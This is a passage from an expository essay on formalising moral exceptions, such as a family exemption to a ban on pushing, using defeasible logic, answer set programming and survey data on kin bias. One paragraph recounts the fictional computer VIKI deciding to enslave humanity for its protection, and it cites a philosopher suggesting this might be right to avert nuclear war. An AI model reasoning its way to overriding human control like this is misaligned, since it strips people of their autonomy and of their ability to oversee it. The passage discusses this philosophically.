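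A more careful repair adds an "unless" clause, so that pushing B is forbidden unless B is a relative whom the push takes out of danger. The program can then classify a push as forbidden only after proving that the exception does not apply. If its records don't show whether a car was coming, it can't reach a verdict using classical logic. The two-line program for the family exemption avoids this problem by treating whatever it cannot establish as false, which classical logic does not do. The rule also needs other exceptions, because players consent to shoves in a rugby match, people push attackers away, and parents restrain small children. The writer has to anticipate every exception, and the program has to rule out each one before it can classify the shove in Case 1 as forbidden.

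The conditions also interact. With *k* yes-or-no conditions there are 2^*k* possible situations. Take five conditions that might bear on a push:

- The push takes B out of danger.
- A warning would work just as well.
- B has told the agent not to touch him.
- The push also hurts a bystander.
- B is the agent's relative.

The five conditions can each hold or not, which gives 32 situations. A writer who considers the conditions one at a time looks at the situation in which none holds and the five in which exactly one does. The other 26 include Case 3, in which the push is a rescue and B is a relative.

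Grouping the situations makes the work manageable. If the push rescues nobody, it is forbidden whatever else is true, which settles 16 situations. If it is a rescue but a warning would do, it is also forbidden, which settles eight more. Eight remain:

| B refused | Bystander hurt | B is a stranger | B is a relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Permitted (Case 4) | Permitted (Case 3) |
| No | Yes | Depends on how badly | Depends on how badly, perhaps with more harm allowed |
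| Yes | No | Depends on whether B had seen the car | The same, though the agent may know B's wishes better |
| Yes | Yes | Depends on both | Depends on both |

Only the top row is settled. The other rows need at least two more conditions, whether the bystander's injury is serious and whether B knew about the car, which raises the number of situations to 2^7 = 128. Adding consent, self-defense and parental authority raises it to 2^10 = 1,024. The shortcut that settled the first 16 situations then no longer works, because a push that rescues nobody may be acceptable in rugby, where players consent to contact.

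B's refusal shows how exceptions can nest. Rescue is an exception to the ban, an informed refusal may be an exception to that exception, and a refusal from a small child probably shouldn't count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls exceptions to exceptions "not unusual" and attributes much of particularism's appeal to observations like this.

### When kinship changes sides

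Moral particularists doubt that sound moral judgment depends on principles. Their main argument is the holism of reasons, the view that a consideration that favors an act in one situation may count against it in another, or not count at all. Dancy illustrates this with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has made blue things look red to you and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

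Kinship seems to matter differently from case to case. In Case 6, being someone's sister is a reason to help him first. In Case 3, kinship appears to make no difference, because the push would be right anyway. If a judge's brother is on trial in her court, their kinship gives her no reason to acquit him and a strong reason not to hear the case. A principle such as "kinship always counts in favor of helping" therefore gives the wrong answer in the judge's case.

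A rule-writer will want to add "unless the agent is acting as a judge". Dancy uses promises to show where adding such exceptions leads. A promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless the act is immoral, unless someone extracted the promise by force, and so on with "no obvious stopping point". He allows that critics may eventually run out of counterexamples, but argues that the promise combined with all these conditions would no longer be a reason, only a guarantee that the combination contains one. In Case 3, the oncoming car is a reason to push. The lack of time to shout is what Dancy calls an enabling condition, which is not itself a reason to push but without which the car would not be one.

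Brad Hooker thinks this distinction is unnecessary and wouldn't establish particularism even if it were sound. The distinction doesn't change a program's verdict, which depends on whether all the conditions hold, but it could improve the program's explanations. For example, a robot that has just knocked someone over should begin its explanation by mentioning the car.

Particularists doubt that moral judgment can become code, and so do some critics of theories built on a single principle. As Selim Berker explains, these critics insist that nobody could program morality into a computer, even in principle, because they think correct verdicts require moral wisdom, a sensitivity to what matters in the case at hand.

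### Rigid and flexible terms

Marcus Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that a machine will do things most people find wrong if programmers define its moral terms rigidly. But if they leave it free to interpret those terms, he warns, it may do so in ways that justify something appalling.

To illustrate a rigid rule, Arvan imagines programmers who want a safe version of Kant's principle of treating people as ends, so they define it as a ban on physically harming anyone who is not already harming someone else. He points out that almost nobody accepts this ban without exception, since it can be right to use force to get a person off an unsafe bridge. The ban isn't safe either, because it would stop the father from bruising his daughter. Arvan argues that listing exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because people disagree about which exceptions are right.

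To illustrate the problem with flexible terms, Arvan describes someone who watches an enemy drown and reasons that he didn't kill anybody, he just didn't help. He also discusses VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, which starts from a law against letting humans come to harm and decides to enslave humanity for its own protection. A machine that interprets terms this flexibly could classify everyone outdoors as "in danger" from traffic and force them inside. It could also count every human being as a "relative", since we all share ancestors. Blocking such readings in advance would make the terms rigid again, and Arvan thinks even enslaving humanity might be right if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone.

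A third option, having machines learn the meanings of moral terms from human behavior, risks copying human failings. Arvan instead proposes giving machines the ability and motive to imagine possible pasts and futures from different points of view, so that they try to stay within meanings the moral community has negotiated.

His argument is strongest against attempts to encode a whole moral theory. An exemption for pushing has only a few terms, and the rule's writer can decide how rigid to make each one. For example, the writer can list exactly who counts as a relative and ban human shields outright, but let the machine estimate how likely the car is to hit someone. People also disagree more about exceptions in some cases than in others. Few would object to a bruise that saves a stranger's life, so little is lost by using a fixed rule for Case 4. But philosophers who have studied the question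 closely disagree about a version of Case 5b in which the bystander dies, and no choice of definitions will hide their disagreement.

### What generalists reply

Generalists, who think moral judgment does depend on principles, can accept that kinship changes sides. As Cullity (2018) points out, that claim is logically independent of the claim that no finite set of exceptionless principles exists. If kinship changes sides in a regular way, a rule can describe the change:

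```
favors(kinship, help(A,B))  if relative(B,A) and not official(help(A,B))
opposes(kinship, help(A,B)) if relative(B,A) and official(help(A,B))
```

Here `official` is true when the agent would be helping in an official role. The condition applies to the act, not the person, so the judge can still pull her brother out of the road on her way home. The rule may need a third line for a firefighter who finds her brother in a burning house.

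Dancy replies that even if such principles were true, they would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness and rightness are, not on whether the same reason can favor an act in one case and count against it in another. A rule-writer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a rule that gives the right answer in the situations a machine will meet is useful even if its success is an accident. But a writer who suspects an accident should be more cautious about using the rule in new situations.

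Generalists also reply that only some reasons vary from case to case. The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, from duties that derive from them. Dancy gives the example of a trip to London to see his son. Whether his son's expecting him is a reason to go depends on whether he promised. Kinship could also be a derived reason. It would favor helping when it brings a commitment or a history of reliance, and oppose helping when it conflicts with a duty to be fair. If so, the writer should encode the commitment and the duty of fairness, and can remove `relative(B,A)` from the rule.

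Ross's approach also removes the contradiction in Case 3. It replaces "pushing is forbidden" with "the fact that an act is a push counts against it", which is compatible with "the fact that an act is a rescue counts in its favor". Both principles apply to the father's push. The program then needs a way to decide which consideration outweighs the other, and Ross offered no exceptionless rule for that. Particularists can hardly provide one, since they tend to deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine. Berker argues that this denial leaves them without a clear idea of what it means for something to "count in favor" of an act.

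There is also a practical case for rules. Dancy's remedy for special pleading is to look again, as hard as one can, at the case at hand. Generalists think this is unrealistic for people, and it does not help a programmer, who has to finish before the case arises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the research comparing rules with expert judgment in other fields suggests that rules do better. Hooker adds that people who follow shared principles are easier to predict and so easier to cooperate with. Dancy thinks people are predictable enough without principles, but pedestrians have far less experience with robots than with each other, so Hooker's point seems stronger for machines.

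Some philosophers keep moral principles but don't require them to hold without exception. Mark Lance and Margaret Little read "lying is wrong" as a claim about normal conditions. In a game where deception is part of the fun, the rule loses its point, as a ban on pushing does in rugby. Richard Holton proposes that moral principles contain an unspoken "that's it". On his view, a push is wrong if it is a push and that's it, meaning that no other principle supersedes the ban, given the facts. This clause replaces the list of exceptions, so the writer can add a principle about rescue later without revising the rule against pushing. A program can apply the clause only if it can tell when one principle supersedes another. Defeasible logic makes this possible by letting stronger rules override weaker ones.

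## Writing the exemption as a rule that can be overridden

A default is a rule that applies unless something overrides it. A program given only the fact that Ivy pushed her brother Ben can conclude by default that she did wrong, then withdraw that conclusion when given the further fact that a car was about to hit him. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding a fact to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. Logics that do allow it are called non-monotonic, and reasoning with rules that other rules can override is called defeasible reasoning.

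Defeasible deontic logic applies this idea to obligations and permissions. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, use it to encode an Australian law against engaging in credit activities without a license. Without the penalties, their encoding is:

```
r1:               ⇒O ¬CreditActivity
r2: CreditLicence ⇒P CreditActivity
r2 > r1
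```

The arrow `⇒O` introduces an obligation, `⇒P` introduces a permission, and `¬` means "not". The first rule has no condition, so it forbids everyone from engaging in credit activities. The second permits license holders to engage in them, and the last line gives the second rule priority.

A program reaches a verdict only if at least one rule supporting it has its conditions met. Every rule for the opposite verdict must also either have unmet conditions or be overridden by an applicable rule for the first verdict. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, liken this to an argument in which one side has to answer every objection. For an unlicensed lender, only the first rule applies, and it forbids the activity. For a licensed lender, both rules apply, and the second overrides the first and permits the activity. The program never draws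 the overridden conclusion, so it avoids the contradiction that such a pair of rules causes in classical logic. Governatori and colleagues show that the computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

### Five rules and their priorities

The ban on pushing can have the same structure. R1 forbids pushing someone. On its own, it gives the right verdict when nobody is in danger (Cases 1 and 2) and the wrong one when the push is a rescue (Cases 3 and 4).

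R2 permits a push that spares the person pushed a clearly greater harm, and it overrides R1. R3 forbids a push if a warning would work as well, and it overrides R2.

R4 permits a push that saves the agent's relative. A writer might add it, ranked above R1, so that the agent may help his relative first in Case 6. But R4 also covers Case 5a, because dragging a stranger in front of the car saves a relative. And unless R3 overrides R4, the agent may knock his sister down when a shout would have been enough.

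R5 therefore forbids a push that harms a third party, meaning anyone the push does not save, and it beats R4. The full set is:

```
R1:                      ⇒O ¬push
R2: saves_person_pushed  ⇒P push      R2 > R1
R3: warning_enough       ⇒O ¬push     R3 > R2, R3 > R4
R4: saves_relative       ⇒P push      R4 > R1
R5: harms_third_party    ⇒O ¬push     R5 > R4
```

If there is no time for a warning, R3 never applies, and the other rules give these verdicts:

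| Case | Rules that forbid the push | Rules that permit it | Deciding priority | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stranger, no danger | R1 | None | None needed | Forbidden |
| 2: relative, no danger | R1 | None | None needed | Forbidden |
| 3: relative, pushed clear | R1 | R2, R4 | R2 > R1 | Permitted |
| 4: stranger, pushed clear | R1 | R2 | R2 > R1 | Permitted |
| 5a: stranger as a shield | R1, R5 | R4 | R5 > R4 | Forbidden |
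| 5b: stranger knocked aside | R1, R5 | R4 | R5 > R4 | Forbidden |
| 6: pushing the relative clear | R1 | R2, R4 | R2 > R1 | Permitted |
| 6: pushing the stranger clear | R1 | R2 | R2 > R1 | Permitted |

In Case 5a, R2 doesn't apply because the stranger gains nothing from being a shield. R4 applies and would override R1, but R5 overrides R4. In Case 6, R5 doesn't apply because the push itself does nothing to the person left in the road.

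The verdict in Case 5b is too strict, since almost anyone would accept that an agent may bruise a bystander to save a life. A sixth rule can correct it:

```
R6: saves_someone, only_minor_side_harm ⇒P push     R6 > R1, R6 > R5, R3 > R6
```

The shove in Case 5b is now permitted. Case 5a stays forbidden, because a broken leg is not minor and is also the means of the rescue. The writer didn't have to edit any of the first five rules, which is the main practical advantage of defeasible rules over a single rule with a growing "unless" clause.

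R4 is the only rule that mentions family, and deleting it changes no verdict in the table. R2 still permits the rescues in Cases 3 and 6, and R1 still forbids using the stranger as a shield. R5 is then unnecessary too, because it only limits R4. The remaining four rules give the right answer in every case.

### The same rules in answer set programming

Answer set programming is a way of writing such rules so that a standard program called a solver can work out what follows from them. In the version below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". X is a particular push, A is the agent and B is the person pushed. The fact `saves(X,C)` means that X spares C a clearly greater harm than it causes C.

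```
forbidden(X) :- push(X,A,B), not permitted(X).
permitted(X) :- push(X,A,B), saves(X,B), not defeated(r2,X).
permitted(X) :- push(X,A,B), saves(X,C), relative(C,A), not defeated(r4,X).
defeated(r2,X) :- warning_enough(X).
defeated(r4,X) :- warning_enough(X).
defeated(r4,X) :- harms(X,D), not saves(X,D).
```

The first line is R1, which any permission overrides. The next two lines are the permissions, R2 and R4. The last three lines specify when R3 or R5 defeats one of those permissions.

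Suppose that in Case 5a Ivy drags Omar, a passer-by, in front of Ben:

```
push(drag,ivy,omar).   saves(drag,ben).   relative(ben,ivy).   harms(drag,omar).
```

The solver tries R2 first and finds no fact establishing that the drag saves Omar. It then tries R4. The drag saves Ben, who is Ivy's relative, but it also harms Omar without saving him, so the last line defeats R4. The solver cannot prove that the drag is permitted any other way, so the first line forbids it.

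The word `not` therefore means "the program cannot prove that", which is weaker than "it is false that". Wright marks the stronger claim with a minus sign, so `-saves(drag,omar)` means that the drag doesn't save Omar. If the program merely lacks `saves(drag,omar)`, the drag may still save him.

An answer set is a set of conclusions that supports itself in this sense. A toy program for Case 3 shows how the test works:

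```
forbidden :- push, not permitted.
permitted :- push, rescue, not forbidden.
push.   rescue.
```

To test the guess that the push is forbidden, the solver deletes the second rule, because it requires the absence of `forbidden`, and drops `not permitted` from the first rule, since the guess doesn't include `permitted`. The remaining rules derive `forbidden`, so the guess passes. The guess that the push is permitted passes in the same way. Because neither rule has priority, the program has two answer sets with opposite verdicts. Deleting `not forbidden` from the second rule gives the rescue rule priority and leaves only the answer set in which the push is permitted.

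The same thing happens in default logic, a non-monotonic logic created by Raymond Reiter. Thomason explains Reiter's example in a review of John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. Applying as many of these defaults as possible without contradiction gives two sets of conclusions, called extensions, and Nixon is a pacifist in only one of them. Ranking the defaults leaves a single extension.

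The six-line program takes `saves` and `harms` as given. The probability threshold for pushing could supply `saves`. For `harms`, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* adds a model of causality to answer set programming, so that the solver can work out what an agent is responsible for.

### When a fact is missing

Because `not` means failure to prove, the program treats missing facts as false. How much this matters in Case 3 depends on the fact:

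| Missing fact | What the program assumes | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The push would save Ben | It wouldn't | Forbids the rescue |
| Ben is Ivy's relative | He isn't | None |
| A warning would be enough | It wouldn't | Permits a needless push |

Missing information about danger is the most costly. If a robot's camera has not yet registered the car, the robot stands still. One more line lets the program recognize that it doesn't know:

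```
unclear(X) :- push(X,A,B), not saves(X,B), not -saves(X,B).
```

This holds when the program can prove neither that the push would save B nor that it wouldn't. The robot can then look again, or estimate the probability and compare it with the threshold.

The missing warning raises the question of who has to prove what. As written, R2 and R4 permit Ivy's push unless someone shows that a shout would work. The writer could reverse this for both rules:

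```
defeated(r2,X) :- push(X,A,B), not -warning_enough(X).
defeated(r4,X) :- push(X,A,B), not -warning_enough(X).
```

Now the push is forbidden until the program proves that a shout would fail, which it may not be able to do in two seconds. Lawyers call this requirement the burden of proof. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) mentions PROLEG, a legal programming language that keeps exceptions separate from failure to prove, to mirror how courts shift this burden.

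Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, object to coding exceptions with this kind of `not` because they doubt that people can easily follow how such programs reach their conclusions. They prefer a logic with an explicit symbol for "ought". But Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that people find logic rules easy to understand. Both can be right, depending on the program. Each line of the six-line program is easy to read, and the program has only one answer set because its rules don't depend on each other in a circle. The toy program is shorter, but its two rules depend on each other, so most readers would need to work through the guesses to see what it implies.

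### Earlier programs for moral exceptions

Ganascia's *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007) uses answer set programming to model lying. In its example, someone in occupied France has hidden a friend, and the Gestapo asks where he is. The program encodes that telling the truth leads to a murder.

In a version based on Aristotle, the agent chooses the action whose worst consequence is least bad. When Ganascia stated that lying and murder are both bad but did not rank them, the agent told the truth in half of the answer sets and lied in the other half. When Ganascia added a line ranking murder as worse than lying, the agent lied in every answer set. In a version based on Kant, the agent considers what would follow if everyone adopted his policy. If everyone may lie, nobody can trust anyone, so the agent has to tell the truth and give up his friend.

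The last version follows Benjamin Constant, who argued against Kant that we owe the truth only to people who deserve it. Ganascia encodes this as a default with an exception. The agent then lies in every answer set, even without the line that ranks lying as less bad than murder. Like R2, Constant's exception includes its own reason, that the listener has no claim to the truth.

Wright objects that Ganascia judges actions by their consequences even in the versions based on Aristotle and Kant, and that the answer sets only reflect choices Ganascia made while coding. The encoding also leaves out the fact that the hidden man in the story is a friend. In the code, telling the truth leads to "murder", so the agent would lie just as readily for a stranger.

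Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, add exceptions to exceptions. In their program, an act with a bad effect is wrong unless the agent was reacting to something that gives him an acceptable motive, and the motive doesn't count if the reaction is out of proportion. Injuring an attacker is therefore not wrong, but injuring someone over an insult is. The program also excuses an agent who responds to a false accusation by lying to save a friend's life.

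This program comes closer to a family exemption, but the friendship exists only inside labels such as `save_life_of_friend`, so the program cannot check whose friend the accused person is. The exemption also covers too much. The rule that defines an exceptional act has a variable for the action, but none of its conditions use that variable, so an agent with a good reason for one act is exempt for every act. If the man who lied for his friend also punched a bystander, the program would excuse the punch. R1 to R6 avoid this problem because every condition is about the particular push.

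The program gives the correct verdict on the insult for a reason Lanzarone and Gobbo did not intend. They describe it as an exception to an exception, but their code lists no acceptable motive for reacting to an insult, so the program never checks the proportionality condition. That condition would matter only if someone added self-defense as a possible motive in that situation.

### When permission to save a relative matters

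R4 made no difference to the verdicts because R1 to R6 contain no duty to rescue. In Case 6, when an agent pushes his relative clear, leaving the stranger in the road is only weakly permitted, meaning that no rule forbids it.

Suppose someone adds R7, which forbids leaving a person in danger whom the agent could easily save. In Case 6 the agent could save either person but not both, so he breaks R7 whatever he does. R4 doesn't help, because it permits pushes and R7 forbids leaving people. The writer has to redirect it:

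```
R4': saving_relative ⇒P leave_stranger     R4' > R7
```

Kinship now affects the verdict. The agent may leave the stranger to save his relative, but R7 still forbids him to leave his relative to save the stranger. Together, a general duty and a permission that covers only one side of the choice amount to a duty to put the relative first. The rule writer may want this for a father and his small daughter. To let the agent choose either person, the writer must also permit him to leave the relative to save the stranger.

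Governatori and colleagues point out that a strong permission, which a rule grants explicitly, can be useful even when it has nothing to override yet, because it can block a prohibition added later. A writer who expects someone to add a duty to rescue could therefore include R4' from the start.

They also describe a common mistake in writing exceptions. Suppose drivers may not make a U-turn at a traffic light unless a sign permits it. If a programmer encodes the exception as an obligation to turn and gives it priority, every driver who sees the sign has to turn around. Writing R2 with `⇒O` instead of `⇒P` would have the same effect. The father would have to push his daughter clear, which most people would accept, but a passer-by would also have to push a stranger clear at the risk of his own life.

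### Where the priorities come from

The verdicts depend on the priorities, which the logic doesn't supply. Ganascia makes the same point, noting that the programmer has to add the line that ranks a lie above a murder and that nothing in the system justifies it.

One common method is to let the more specific rule override the more general one. Every push that saves the person pushed is a push, so R2 is more specific than R1 and overrides it automatically. This doesn't work for R4 and R5, because neither is a special case of the other. Some pushes that save a relative harm a third party and some don't, and many pushes that harm a third party save nobody.

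Specificity can also favor the wrong rule. In Wright's example, there are three rules: killers should be punished, soldiers are killers, and soldiers should not be punished. The third rule is more specific than the first, but it shouldn't protect a soldier who commits war crimes. The method is also easy to exploit. A rule that permits dragging a stranger in front of one's relative is more specific than a ban on harming third parties, so it would override the ban just because its author had added conditions.

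Wright argues that courts and legislatures, not programmers or logicians, should set the priorities. The solver should list each consistent way to resolve a conflict so that someone with authority can choose. Wright's example is a killing that meets the legal definitions of both murder and self-defense. The program returns one answer set in which the killing is forbidden and one in which it is permitted. Because the common law accepts self-defense as a justification, Wright adds a fixed exception to the rule against murder, which leaves only the answer set that permits the killing.

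This works well when the law has already decided the question, as it largely has for the bruise in Case 5b. It helps less with conflicts that no court has considered. Suppose a father pushes his daughter out of danger and she knocks a cyclist off his bike, breaking his arm. R2 permits the push, R5 forbids it, and neither has priority, so defeasible logic gives no verdict. The six-line program permits the push because it has no line that makes harm to a third party defeat R2. A writer who moves from one notation to the other can therefore settle a moral question without noticing.

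Horty's article *Reasons as Defaults* describes a logic in which a reasoner uses further defaults to work out which default is stronger. A program could have a default that rules protecting bystanders override rules favoring relatives, with an exception for trivial harm, and derive both R5 > R4 and R6 > R5 from it. The writer still has to choose that default, but can defend one general principle more easily than a long list of rankings.

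Horty takes the reasons for a conclusion to be the premises of the defaults that produced it. In Case 3, the reason for the push is that it spares the daughter a greater harm. If R4 is in the program, "she is my daughter" also counts as a reason, although the push would be right without it. Horty also allows one reason to remove another from consideration instead of outweighing it. R3 is best understood this way, because it removes the reason to push when there is time to shout and Dancy's enabling condition is therefore not met. *Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* (2018) notes that Horty's framework covers both tasks, while two rival logics have a narrower scope.

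Thomason points out that when rules can defeat other rules, a cautious reasoner who refuses to rely on doubtful defaults may end up believing more than a less cautious one. For example, a designer who isn't sure when a shout would work might delete R3 to be safe. But without R3, R2 would permit needless pushes, so the machine would push people more often.

### Two daughters in danger

Priorities also can't resolve every conflict. If both people in Case 6 are the agent's daughters and R7 requires him to save each of them, no priority ranks one above the other.

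Governatori and colleagues describe a similar conflict in their logic. One rule bars vehicles from a park, another requires vehicles to enter in an emergency, and neither rule has priority. The logic derives neither obligation, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. If a programmer encodes saving one daughter as the opposite of saving the other, the logic likewise gives the father no duty to save either, and he breaks no rule by staying on the sidewalk.

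Horty's logic can avoid this. There are two extensions, and the father saves a different daughter in each. Thomason explains that Horty derives obligations from extensions in two ways. Under the credulous method, an obligation holds if at least one extension supports it, so the father ought to save each daughter and cannot do all he ought to do. Under the skeptical method, an obligation holds only if every extension supports it. Both extensions support saving one daughter or the other, so he has a duty to save one of them but no duty to save either in particular.

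A machine still has to move toward one of them. Thomason notes that an agent can't act on what all its possible plans have in common, because that may not be a coherent plan. In answer set programming, the writer can require exactly one rescue:

`1 { save(D) : daughter_in_danger(D) } 1.`

The solver returns two answer sets, and the machine can pick the closer daughter, or choose at random if they are equally close. The writer should label this rule as a tiebreaker so that nobody mistakes it for a moral ranking.

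### Duties that arise after a breach

Some duties apply only to people who have already broken a rule. For example, if Ivy pushes Omar for no reason, she should help him up. Furbach and Schon compare two ways to write a conditional duty in standard deontic logic. The first is "if she pushes him, she ought to help him", and the second is "it ought to be the case that if she pushes him, she helps him". They prefer the first because the second easily leads to inconsistent rules. The second form is also too easy to satisfy. If she ought not to push him, then she doesn't push him in any ideal situation, so "it ought to be the case that if she pushes him, she walks away laughing" is also true.

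Governatori and colleagues use a special symbol, ⊗, for duties that take effect when an earlier one fails. Their example is an invoice:

`Invoice ⇒O PayBy7days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest`

The customer must pay within seven days, or failing that, pay with 5 percent interest, or failing that, with 10 percent. A customer who pays the full amount with 10 percent interest has complied with the contract, though less well than one who paid on time. If the writer had used three separate rules, the same customer would have broken two of them.

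That treatment suits a late payment better than an assault. If the writer extends R1 to `⇒O ¬push ⊗ help_up ⊗ compensate`, a machine that shoves a stranger and then pays him has complied with the rule, so it could treat shoving as acceptable as long as it pays compensation. For pushing, the writer should keep the duties separate, so that the program records the breach even if the machine makes up for it.

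### Exceptions in legal code, and machines that write them

Programmers who encode statutes face the same task, because laws often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. In Catala, a programming language for law, a programmer can mark one definition as an exception to another. The exception wins when its condition holds, and if two unranked exceptions conflict, the program reports an error instead of choosing. LegalRuleML, an XML format for legal rules, can state a priority separately from the rules it ranks:

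`<lrml:Override over="#R2" under="#R1"/>`

Nguyen and colleagues use a simpler format called Pythen, in which each rule has a list of conditions and a list of exceptions, and any exception that holds defeats the rule. R2 and R3 would fit into one entry:

```
"p": "push_permitted",
"op": "ALL",
"conditions": ["push_spares_person_greater_harm"],
"exceptions": ["warning_would_be_enough"]
```

Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day by hand. They tested whether language models could translate part of an Australian telecommunications code that covers complaint handling into defeasible deontic logic, and compared the results with 52 rules written by experts.

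| Measure | Best result |
|---|---|
| Obligations, permissions and prohibitions labeled correctly | 100% |
| Generated rules whose conclusion matched an expert rule | 93.33% |
| Generated rules that matched an expert rule in full | 80.56% |
| Expert rules that a model reproduced in full | 69.23% |

These figures come from different setups, and no single setup achieved them all. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Those tested didn't confuse "may" with "must" and usually got the conclusion right, but they had more trouble with the conditions. This pattern still matters for anyone writing an exemption, because the conditions distinguish a rescue from an assault.

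One of their errors would be easy to repeat when writing the rules on pushing. A model correctly wrote four rules permitting a company to close a complaint, for example with the customer's consent. It then wrote a ban on closing complaints that applied only if none of the four permissions did. A plain ban would have been enough, since the permissions override it. The equivalent mistake would be to copy every exception into R1, which someone would then have to revise whenever a new exception was added.

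The expert rules are also an imperfect standard. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. They agreed on about 3 percent, even counting rules that meant the same thing in different words. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26 and 53 percent. A model that disagrees with an expert may therefore have found another reasonable reading. The result also suggests that people who write an exemption together should define terms such as "relative" and "saves" before writing any rules.

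Nguyen and colleagues had one AI agent turn articles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, into stories, facts and rules, and had four others score the results for realism, format, logic and legal accuracy. Of the 400 samples that passed, human reviewers selected 120 for closer study. The agents did well when a right depended on a clear list of conditions, such as the right to take one's data to a competitor. They did worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, and violations that consist of failing to act. Some faulty rules ran without errors and passed all the automatic checks.

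In one such failure, a company hired a health provider to examine its workers. The law allows the provider to process medical data, but the AI agents applied that exception to the whole program, so the company's personnel department could use the data too. They had attached the exception to the activity instead of to the party entitled to it. A family exemption can go wrong in the same way. If Ivy and Omar pull Ben out of the road together, and the rule checks only that "the rescue saves a relative", Omar also gets the extra latitude meant for family. The condition `relative(C,A)` prevents this because the program must check it separately for each person who acts.

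## Turning family ties into numerical weights

A priority determines which of two conflicting rules prevails, but not how much more important that rule is. In a rescue, the right choice often depends on how severe the harm would be, such as whether a bystander would suffer a bruise, a broken leg or death. A program can account for severity by scoring each act as the sum of its good and bad effects on everyone, with extra weight for effects on relatives. A kin weight is a number specifying how much a relative's welfare counts compared with a stranger's. If it is 30, a relative's broken leg counts as much as the broken legs of 30 strangers.

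Experiments on how people treat relatives may not give a rule-writer a single weight for family ties, because participants' answers can differ greatly depending on whether they are asked what they would do or what is right.

### What people would do and what they think is right

Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, asked 652 people at a farmer's market in the United States whether they would flip a switch to divert a trolley from five people toward one. If that one person was a stranger, 77.4 percent said they would. The share fell to 51.8 percent for a cousin or great-aunt, 47.4 percent for relatives such as a grandparent or half-brother, and 34.3 percent for a parent, sibling or child. In a second study, with 956 students, only 24.8 percent of those in a relationship said they would sacrifice their partner. Shared genes therefore cannot be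 the only reason people refuse, since a partner is not a blood relative.

Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012), in *Hamilton vs. Kant*, asked 1,290 people whether they would kill one person to save five others of the same type, such as one brother to save five brothers. Participants were more willing to kill a brother or a friend than a stranger. This need not conflict with the farmer's market results, because here the people saved are also brothers or friends.

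One of their scenarios resembles Case 5a, in which the agent uses a stranger as a shield. The participant can save five brothers from a trolley by pushing a stranger off a footbridge to his death. Oda (2013), in *Refusal of Killing a Stranger to Save Five Brothers*, repeated it with Japanese undergraduates and compared the answers:

| Answer | Online participants (94) | Japanese undergraduates (115) |
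|---|---|---|
| I would push | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Pushing is wrong | 85.1% | 74.8% |
| Not pushing is wrong | 66.0% | 20.9% |
| Pushing is worse than not pushing | 63.8% | 79.1% |

In both groups, more than half said they would push, and a large majority thought pushing was wrong. The two shares for the students add up to 131.3 percent, so at least 31 percent must have said they would do something they considered wrong, as must at least 41 percent of the online participants. Even the students who would push expected people in general to think better of someone who refused.

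A programmer who took the first row as evidence of what is permissible would therefore build a machine that does what most people condemn. Another problem is that at least half of the online participants thought pushing and not pushing were both wrong. Perhaps they saw a conflict of duties with no blameless option. A program that can only label each act "permitted" or "forbidden" would have to label both forbidden.

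The same gap appears when the relative is the wrongdoer. Lee and Holyoak (2019), in *But he's my brother*, asked people to imagine witnessing a crime, such as a man punching a drunk and running away, and then told them he was either a stranger or their brother. In an experiment whose stories left no doubt about his guilt, the 327 participants judged the crime equally unethical whoever had committed it, but their average willingness to report it to the police, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 4.93 for a stranger and 3.44 for a brother.

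In an earlier experiment with 169 people, the stories left open whether the man had acted in self-defense. Participants were less inclined to believe that a brother had committed the crime, and they judged his behavior less unethical. A third experiment, with 341 people, replicated both results. These findings matter for both the facts a program receives and the weights it applies. If a user describes an ambiguous shove by his own brother, the description may already favor the brother, and a kin weight would then count the tie a second time.

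Language models also answer differently when asked what is right and what people actually do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of six models on reporting wrongdoing that ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that put someone in the hospital. Every model answered that reporting was right in the great majority of cases. The models answered much less often that people do report, especially when the wrongdoer was a family member. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what was right. A programmer who used a model's answers to set a kin weight would get a different number depending on the question.

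### Favoring relatives when nobody gets hurt

Case 6, in which the agent can save only one of two people, is a choice about whom to help. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, studied everyday versions of it in five studies with 1,399 Americans. In one story, John sees two people moving into apartments down the hall. One is a stranger and the other is a cousin he hasn't spoken to in years, and he helps one of them carry furniture. Participants in the fourth study rated the moral goodness of people like John from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good):

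| What the person did | Stranger | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Helped the only person who needed it | 7.73 | 7.63 |
| Helped this person instead of the other | 5.80 | 6.35 |
| Failed to help the only person who needed it | 4.80 | 4.28 |

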